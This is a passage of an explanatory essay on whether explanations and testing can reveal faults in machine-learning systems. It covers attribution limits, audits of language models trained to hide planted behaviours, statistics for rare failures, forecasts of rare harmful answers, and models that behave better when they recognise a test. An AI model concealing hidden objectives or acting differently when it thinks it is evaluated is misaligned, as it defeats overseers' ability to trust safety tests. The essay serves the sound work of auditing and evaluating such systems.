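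With a single input, completeness alone determines the attribution. For an applicant earning £30,000, it is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 under both models. If the applicant's income rises to £40,000, the score rises to 0.7 under model A but falls to 0.5 under model B. The attribution doesn't reveal this difference because it depends on the average over all five incomes, and a flexible model can combine almost any behaviour near £30,000 with almost any average.

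The main theorem turns this into a limit on what anyone can learn from the scores. Suppose an auditor uses only the scores to decide whether a model responds to an input. Let *sensitivity* be the auditor's guaranteed chance of flagging a model that does respond, and *specificity* the guaranteed chance of clearing one that doesn't. Then:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin would catch half of the models that respond and clear half of those that don't, which already adds up to 1. An auditor who wants to be sure of catching 90% of the models that respond can be sure of clearing only 10% of those that don't. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a practical example, a study of cancer trials that took near-zero SHAP values to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

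The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that misleading models exist but not that training tends to produce them. It also applies only to flexible classes of models, which include neural networks but not linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could indicate if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to small changes in that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image results may understate how well the methods work in practice, because each input was a single pixel and people usually look at whole regions of a heat map.

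The paper's alternative is to query the model directly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. By the paper's formula, n random queries catch a model that responds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

and never flag one that doesn't. Five queries are enough for 92%. For ten inputs together, such as the pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 queries would be needed for roughly 90%, because the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Direct queries are therefore an excellent way to check a few suspicious inputs, but the auditor has to know which inputs are suspicious.

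### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can raise that suspicion. They trained networks to rely on a *spurious cue*, something that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. For one cue, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in the pre-puberty group. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images made it predict the associated group more than 85% of the time. They also used stripes and a blurred background as cues, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

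They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which two identical images score 1. On the tagged hand X-rays, the simplest method's heat maps for the faulty network scored 0.65 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Someone who suspected the tag could therefore see it in the heat map. But the maps for a sound network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.56, so the tag stood out almost as much when the network wasn't using it.

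On X-rays without a tag, the two networks' maps had a similarity of 0.37, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with, and a heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. For the blurred background, the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare explanation types on this task. This claim and the earlier one could both be true, because an explanation can contain information about a cue without anyone noticing it. Experiments with people are therefore more informative.

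Adebayo and colleagues ran one with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and only some of them received a warning about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
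|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't already suspect the cue. The median ratings are slightly more favourable. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people without explanations rated both the same. But the faulty model's rating of 3 is neutral and probably wouldn't stop anyone from using it.

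Only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. Concept scores measure how much an output depends on something the user names in advance, so they are a tool for checking a suspicion. A strong alternative is to add the suspected tag to images and count the changed predictions, which is how the researchers established that the network used the tag.

### Watching a model at work

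People might notice more of a model's faults if they could see exactly how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each flat, adding up a fixed amount for each bathroom, square foot and so on. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the predictions, which were the same for everyone.

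People who could see the two-feature model's workings were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they didn't follow its advice any more closely than others did on ordinary flats, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the flat far too high. Participants who could see that figure corrected the price less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, had the same result.

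The likely reason is that the extra detail distracted people from the odd flat. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that a flat was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. The note contained no information about how the model worked, and a developer could produce it by comparing each flat with the training data.

The participants were members of the public, and the main result comes from a single unusual flat, so it may not apply to radiologists or air traffic controllers. The result is still a good reason not to assume that showing controllers a tool's assumed climb rate will help them catch more of its mistakes. The participants were also estimating prices as they used the model, whereas the doctors in the pneumonia project were examining a model before anyone used it. Reading a model may therefore help an auditor who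 has time to study it much more than a user who has to make a decision.

### Searching language models for planted behaviour

Researchers have tried to measure what auditors can find in language models by planting a fault and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams with different levels of access examined a model trained to seek high marks from the system that graded it, even where this conflicted with what people wanted. Three of the teams found this hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that such audits can succeed, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of better access from the effect of better auditors. The teams also couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

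There is a plausible argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) argues that a model has to represent a secret internally to use it, so researchers should be able to extract the secret even if the model never states it.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools of this kind on a larger scale by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools.

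With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools raised this to 58% by using a second language model to write many different prompts, such as unfinished texts for the target to continue, without examining the target's internals. Tools that examined or altered the model's internals helped only on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone, probably because it followed false leads from noisy results.

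A sparse autoencoder helped the agent find one behaviour, but two tools that generate prompts helped more. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this by chatting in 1 of 16 audits of the version that was easiest to audit. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features related to AI governance, asked about policy, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16. Two of the prompt-generating tools raised this to 15 of 16.

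Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none. The narrow training used to plant a behaviour can also leave unusual traces inside the model, which may make planted faults easier to find than natural ones with tools that examine a model's internals.

#### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked at natural faults instead. For example, Google's Gemma 3 model had to explain a short program containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30. It apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

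The team collected 1,294 claims of this kind about Gemma, each predicting that a particular edit would substantially change a behaviour, and half were true. Another language model then judged each claim, either from the text of the conversation alone or with one of three tools that describe Gemma's internal activity. None of the tools helped. They changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. For one tool, only 0.6% of the true claims came with an explicit statement that that part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

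The tools could still be useful for suggesting causes to test. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an internal tool had revealed why a model behaved oddly. They gave two language models a description of each behaviour without the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An auditor may therefore get many ideas for tests by asking a chatbot.

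Some causes of a model's behaviour are much harder to test. If a model behaves well because it has recognised an evaluation, but never says so, there may be no clean edit to the prompt that would reveal this. Tools that examine a model's internals are most valuable in such cases, because little else is available. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that nobody can check the tools' answers in these cases either, and that poor results on questions with known answers are a bad sign for the harder ones.

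### An audit by queries alone

The most direct comparison between an explanation and a test comes from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on records from a trial of 19,435 patients to predict how stroke patients would fare. They then made 24 flawed copies of these models. Some underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump at a certain age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke. The flaws were fairly large, so that a patient in an underestimated group whose risk should have been 50%, for example, got a prediction of 27%.

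OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told about any planted flaws. It had to explain what the model computed and list any problems. It could enter invented patients into the model and see the predictions, but it had no access to the model's internals or to what happened to real patients.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison found all 24 flaws. The program had an advantage, because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to decide what would count as a flaw, which is closer to a real auditor's position.

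It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 that could be checked failed the check. Most of the failed reports described steps that existed but were too small to pass, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. Each audit produced about 11 checkable reports, and a hospital would have to test each one before acting on it.

This was an explanation in that a reader could learn from it how the model worked, but GPT-6 Astra produced it by testing. Liu and Yang found that seeing the weights of two unflawed neural networks made the descriptions only slightly more faithful. They didn't repeat this with flawed networks, so the study doesn't show whether seeing the weights would have exposed more flaws.

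### Testing the explanations themselves

Engineers who use explanations as evidence also need to know how far they can rely on them. One approach is to treat the explanation method as a component that can fail. Reliability engineers could reuse the calculation for the underwater robot, but count a failure when a slight disturbance to the image changes the heat map without changing the prediction.

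Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a more general score, the Explanation Reliability Index:

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after small, realistic changes. A score of 1 means that the explanation never changes. Different versions of the index use different changes:

- **Noise.** Slightly altered inputs should get similar explanations.
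- **Redundancy.** If a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the duplicate shouldn't change how much temperature appears to matter.
- **Updates.** Retraining a model without much effect on its predictions shouldn't transform the explanations.
- **Drift.** Explanations should change gradually as the data shift or as time passes.

The index measures only stability, so a method that answers "the patient's sedation level" for every patient and every model would score a perfect 1. Some of the better scorers in the paper's benchmark are statistical measures of how strongly an input and an output vary together over a whole dataset. These measures don't explain individual outputs. Because the index is an average, it can also hide rare failures. If an explanation stays the same after 99 of 100 small changes and moves by a distance of 1 after the remaining one, the index is still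 0.99.

A faithful explanation sometimes has to be unstable. If a lending rule approves anyone earning over £30,000, a £20 difference in income can reverse the decision, and the explanation should reverse with it. Sengupta and colleagues say the index is meant to complement measures of faithfulness, not replace them. A low score is a useful reason to investigate, but a high score is not very informative on its own.

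An explanation checks the model, an index checks the explanation, and then something has to check the index. This looks like the regress that Durán and Jongsma warned about, but an experiment can end it because its result doesn't need another check of the same kind. If variable names misled Gemma, for example, renaming them should remove the mistake. Once someone has renamed them and counted the results, the claim doesn't need a stability score. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues end the regress differently, because a bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee. The problem remains where neither an experiment nor a proof is available, as with a model that may have silently recognised an evaluation.

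### Three uses of an explanation

People use explanations to decide where to test, to confirm a fault they already suspect, and to argue that a model has no fault. The evidence for these uses differs a lot.

The best-supported use of explanations is deciding where to test. A wrong suggestion wastes only the time it takes to check, so an explanation can be useful even if it is often wrong. The asthma rule led to the right question, as did the autoencoder in half of the audits that looked for scepticism about regulation. It is less clear that explanations of neural networks are better for this than sources of ideas that take less effort, such as automatically generated prompts or a language model's guesses.

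The case for using explanations to confirm a suspected fault is weaker. The heat maps in the tag experiment highlighted the tag for both sound and faulty networks, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the network relies on it. Changing the input and watching the output is usually a better test. An explanation may be more useful when the input is hard to change. A label is easy to erase from an X-ray, but it is hard to make the patient's bones look 20 years older without changing anything else.

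Most of the evidence is against using explanations to show that a model has no fault. An attribution of zero doesn't mean that a model ignores an input, and a heat map can't highlight a cue that isn't in the picture. Repeating an audit may not help, because GPT-6 Astra missed the same flaw in all three attempts. A reassuring explanation is therefore not enough to show in an assurance case that a fault is absent. The exception is a mathematical proof, which so far works only for tiny networks.

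### An experiment that would settle more of it

None of these studies fully answers whether explanations reveal faults that testing would miss. The comparison group in the dog-breed study saw only predictions and couldn't run tests. AuditBench's comparison group could run tests, but the study included no sound models. Liu and Yang included sound models but gave nobody access to the internals of a flawed one.

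A better experiment would start with a set of models, half of them sound and half with planted faults that don't show up in held-out tests. Auditors who don't know which is which would be randomly assigned to one of three groups:

1. Auditors who can run any test they like, with help from a language model.
2. Auditors who can do the same and also get explanations of the model.
3. Auditors who can do the same but unknowingly get explanations of a different model.

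The third group controls for the possibility that any explanation, true or false, makes people more suspicious or thorough. All three groups would need the same total budget, so if the explanations take two hours to produce and read, the auditors who use them would have two hours less for testing. The researchers would count false alarms on sound models as well as faults found. If testing alone finds 60% of the faults and explanations raise this to 80%, they would need about 80 independent audits of faulty models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

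The same experiment could assess the third use. Each auditor would state a probability that the model is sound, and the researchers would check whether explanations make those probabilities more accurate.

Planted faults include only those that somebody thought of. To include unanticipated faults, the researchers could add models that organisations withdrew after something went wrong in use, along with similar models that have worked well for years. Auditors would get only the information available before the failure. The withdrawn models would be harder to collect, and some auditors might recognise a well-known case, but the faults in these models would be closest to those that explanations are supposed to reveal.

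## Can testing show that a serious failure is rare?

Auditors need to estimate how often a known fault will cause harm and put an upper limit on the harm that undiscovered faults could cause. They usually do both by running the system many times and counting failures, which works well when failures are fairly common. If the system may fail only once in a million or a billion uses, this can require an impractical number of trials. A language model may also behave differently during a test because it detects that it is being tested.

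### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose the makers of the X-ray program want to claim that it makes a dangerous mistake on fewer than 1 film in 1,000. They run it on n films and see no dangerous mistakes. If the true rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To make the claim with 95% confidence, they need enough films that a program with a rate of p would get a clean result at most 5% of the time:

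(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 films without a dangerous mistake, and a claim of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one mistake occurs, the number of films needed rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

The formula assumes that the films come from the program's operational profile, that the program doesn't change during the test, that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, and that the testers notice every mistake.

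The 95% means that a program with a failure rate of exactly p would fail the test 95% of the time. It is easy to misread as the probability that a program that passes is good enough, which also depends on how many of the submitted programs are bad. Suppose 1,000 companies each submit a program, and 900 of the programs have a failure rate of exactly p while the other 100 never fail. The test passes all 100 good programs and about 45 of the bad ones (5% of 900), so about 31% of the programs that pass are bad, even though all of them met the 95% standard.

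The test also often rejects good programs. A program that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure. That chance rises to 74% if the program fails at a tenth of the permitted rate.

### A billion hours and 275 million miles

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By the formula, demonstrating this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten copies of the system running day and night would need about 34,000 years.

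The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. The requirement formally excluded software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable because engineers put numbers on all the other risks.

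Human drivers are the benchmark for self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, use the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least this safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

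That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars are about as safe as human drivers and the company wants to estimate their death rate to within 20%, it needs to observe about 96 deaths. That would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles of driving over 400 years.

Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are about 70 times as common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be good evidence that a car's injury rate is no higher than theirs. Testing can therefore support useful claims about injuries before a car goes on sale. But a low injury rate doesn't show that the death rate is also low, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed.

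### The ways out that engineers considered in 1993

In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined several ways to get by with less testing and found that none worked for software such as flight controls.

One approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one fix to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, reaching a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights would require removing 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

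Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from one command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new bug, so engineers need further testing to trust the repaired program. This is a particular problem for machine learning, because retraining a network to correct one mistake can change its answers to many other inputs.

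#### Three programs instead of one

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers would then only have to test each version enough to show that it fails no more than once in a million runs.

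The engineers would also have to show that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would rarely fail together more than once in several billion hours. If two versions instead failed together once in 10 million hours, the engineers could test for 100 years and most likely never see it. In an experiment with less reliable programs, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

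Even teams that never communicate can produce programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random 10% of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, any two programs would both fail on 1 input in a million. Instead, both fail on about 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), 100 times as often.

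#### Faster tests

Butler and Finelli did find an exception, a system that receives only one input a day and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second. It would produce its first failure after about 1.3 years of testing, compared with over a million years for a flight-control system held to the same standard. The X-ray program is closer to the first system, because a computer can run it on a year's worth of films overnight. But someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for each film, which is likely to take far longer than running the program.

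Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question and acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. They thought the main doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software checking the results was correct. They also complained that people had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim was credible. They had meant that each system has its own limit, which depends on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

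### Starting from the least favourable belief

The X-ray example showed that what a clean test means depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. In Bayesian statistics, the tester states those beliefs as a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini used this method to work out what someone with no prior knowledge can learn from a clean test. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is:

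t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a tester knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without one. The chance that it will run for another billion is about one in a million. To have a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the tester would first have to observe a billion hours without one.

Knowledge from outside the tests can therefore help a great deal, but it seldom provides a full probability distribution. An engineer may have good grounds for being 90% confident that a car meets its design goal but no idea how to spread the other 10% across the worse failure rates. If the engineer chooses a distribution for convenience, that choice adds assumptions that no evidence supports, and when the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the answer.

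*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this. The engineer states only what the evidence supports, and the method considers every prior consistent with it. It then uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Suppose engineers have confidence θ that a car's death rate is no higher than ε, and they want to claim that it is below a less demanding limit p. If nobody has died, the least favourable prior has just two possibilities:

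- With probability θ, the rate is exactly ε, which is as bad as the engineers' belief allows.
- With probability 1 − θ, the rate is just above p. The claim is then false, but only barely, so a clean record does as little as possible to rule this out.

After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. These are the miles the cars need for 95% confidence. The figures for 10% and 90% come from the paper, and the other two follow from the formula:

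| Confidence beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

If the engineers are 50% confident before testing, the required mileage is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. If they are 95% confident, they need no road test, because they are already confident enough. So when the required mileage is feasible, that is mostly because of what the engineers already believed.

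#### Where 90% could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on guards that work without machine learning, such as one that stops the car. The record of similar systems indicates how often ordinary verification of such guards has been right. Dong and colleagues want their Reliability Assessment Model to supply some of the prior knowledge about the learned parts.

Both are sensible sources, but it is hard to reach 90%. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight earlier successes therefore give 90%. But a success here would be a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and establishing that by driving takes about 27 billion miles for each car model. Collecting the record needed to justify the belief would therefore take far more driving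 than the 275 million miles the belief was supposed to save.

The method is also very sensitive to failures. By the formula in the paper, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas in the classical calculation it rises only from 275 million to about 435 million. The increase is larger because the least favourable prior now treats good cars as almost perfect, which makes a death strong evidence that the car is a bad one. This is reasonable, since someone who was 90% sure that a car would kill only one person in 9 billion miles ought to be alarmed by a death in the first 69 million.

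#### New versions and small steps

Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death when the company updates its software. Zhao and colleagues find that the old miles count in full if the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse. If they are 99% confident, the new version has to drive about 19 million miles of its own, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million. A company can therefore lose most of its evidence by making an update that is probably an improvement, which matters for AI developers who replace their models every few months.

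A company can reduce the problem by making a smaller safety claim at each stage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes *confidence bootstrapping*, a proposal in which a company deploys cars in stages and the evidence from each stage has to justify only the next one. Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies that after 10 million miles without a death, there is a 91% chance of driving another million without one, even with no prior knowledge. This is a reasonable way to limit the damage from a bad design, but the early stages take place on public roads, so other road users bear some of the risk while the company collects its evidence.

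### Forecasting the worst query

A language model may answer billions of queries a day, while a safety test typically uses hundreds or thousands. By the formula for clean tests, a test of 1,000 answers, all harmless, supports only the claim that at most 3 in 1,000 answers are harmful. That rate would still allow millions of harmful answers a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to get a harmful answer, which they call the query's *elicitation probability*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. For one particular answer, researchers can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, even if the model never produces that answer in testing. A test in which every answer was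 harmless can therefore still show that some queries were more likely than others to get a harmful one.

They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to grow in a regular way as the set gets larger. If p is the highest probability expected among n queries, then approximately:

−ln(−ln p) = A + B × ln n

To forecast, they take the ten queries with the highest probabilities in the test, fit the straight line to them, and extend it to the number of queries expected in use. Here is an invented example in which A and B have convenient values:

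| Queries | Highest chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the number of zeros in the riskiest query's odds of getting a harmful answer (written as 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on) halves. The developer has probably seen no harmful answers in the test, but can expect 100,000 queries to include one that gets a harmful answer 10% of the time. The forecast can also combine many small risks. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

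#### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested versions of its Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then checked the forecasts against those sets. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close.

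The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, underestimated it 72% of the time.

The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who relies on a single forecast wouldn't know which group it belonged to.

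The forecasts did better in a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The researchers sampled many answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key piece of information, instead of calculating the probability of one exact answer. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The researchers also tried to forecast whether a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer under one of many sets of instructions. Where the model hadn't chosen such an answer in the test, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. This advantage is fairly small, and the questions were multiple choice.

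#### When they should fail

The line describes only the kinds of query in the test. Suppose one query in 50,000 has an odd format that gets a harmful answer half the time, for reasons that don't affect any other query. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one. If it doesn't, the ten highest results won't reflect the format and the forecast will miss it, even though 100,000 queries would include about two. The forecast can miss a trigger such as a secret password in the same way.

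Jones and colleagues assume that the queries a model receives in use come from the same source as the test queries. They acknowledge that this may not hold, because attackers adjust their queries after seeing what the model does, and ordinary users find new uses for it. They suggest taking test queries from earlier use and updating the forecasts after release, which should help more with ordinary users than with attackers.

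They also never checked a forecast for more than 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They think the method could extend this far with only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. Perhaps it could, but Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because a trend may not continue beyond the range where people can check it. The forecasts seem most useful as a warning. A line that rises quickly is a good reason to fix the model before release, but a low forecast is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

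### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Unlike a car, a language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, for instance because a scenario is too neat or a file has an implausible name. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*, and it need not involve any intention to deceive. But if it changes how the model behaves, the test no longer measures how the model behaves in use.

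Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 task in 1,000, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. A developer runs 3,000 tests and hopes to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. Only 300 of them could have revealed anything. The chance of a clean result is:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

The developer believes that a model this bad would pass only 5% of the time. Bringing the actual chance down to 5% would take about 30,000 tests, ten times as many. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough. In practice, nobody knows what share of the tests the model recognises (90% in this example), so the developer can't correct for it.

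In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found evidence that awareness of possibly being tested made models less likely to act covertly, and that a lack of this awareness made them more likely to.

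The rise comes from one training run, so it doesn't show how fast awareness grows in general. It also reflects only what the model wrote. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility and then act as it would have anyway. Dropping the 20.6% and counting failures in the rest wouldn't solve the problem, because the remaining tests may include some the model recognised silently, and they may be mostly the easier or duller tasks.

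### Looking inside the model to check the test

Since the written reasoning may be incomplete, some developers also look at the model's internal activity and report the results in *system cards*, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, published in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal patterns linked to recognising a test, suppressed them, and reran some of the safety tests. The model misbehaved more often in some of these tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested, which might not happen in use. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that recognising tests didn't account for all of the model's improvement over earlier ones. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, includes the same kind of check.

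Suppressing the pattern is a better use of a model's internals than only reading them, because it is an experiment whose result could count for or against the original test. If misbehaviour increases, the researchers have good reason to distrust that test. They should also suppress unrelated patterns to the same degree, since any interference might make a model behave worse.

If misbehaviour doesn't increase, the model may behave as well in use as it does in tests, which is what the developer hopes. But the researchers may have found only some of the patterns involved, or a pattern that responds to fictional or dangerous situations instead of tests. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues studied did not help identify what caused a model's behaviour even when the cause was known, so a reassuring result deserves some caution. The experiment also measures an altered model, not the one the developer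 releases.

#### What would show that the check works

The developer needs the corrected test to predict how often the model misbehaves in use. Suppose the ordinary test gives a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the corrected test, with the patterns suppressed, gives 1 in 1,000. In 100,000 real tasks, the ordinary test predicts about 10 cases and the corrected test about 100. Reviewers could examine those tasks and count the cases. If they found about 100, the corrected test would have predicted the rate correctly and the ordinary test would have underestimated it. A count of 100 is also enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The reviewers would have to identify misbehaviour without using the same internal patterns, or they might repeat the corrected test's mistakes.

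One success could be luck, so researchers would need to repeat this with many models, preferably ones that nobody had used to develop the check. The set should include models that behave as well in use as in tests, and the check should barely change the estimate for these. A check that made every model look ten times worse would seem to work on models that behave worse in use, but it couldn't distinguish them from the others.

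Researchers could start with models they have trained to behave differently in tests than in use, because they would know how often each one fails in use. Another team, without that knowledge, would use the check to estimate those rates. Good results would be encouraging, but planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises naturally, as with AuditBench.

Even very good results would cover only misbehaviour that is common enough to be counted. To confirm that the check also works for a failure that happens once in a billion tasks, reviewers would have to examine several billion tasks.

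## Can different kinds of evidence be combined?

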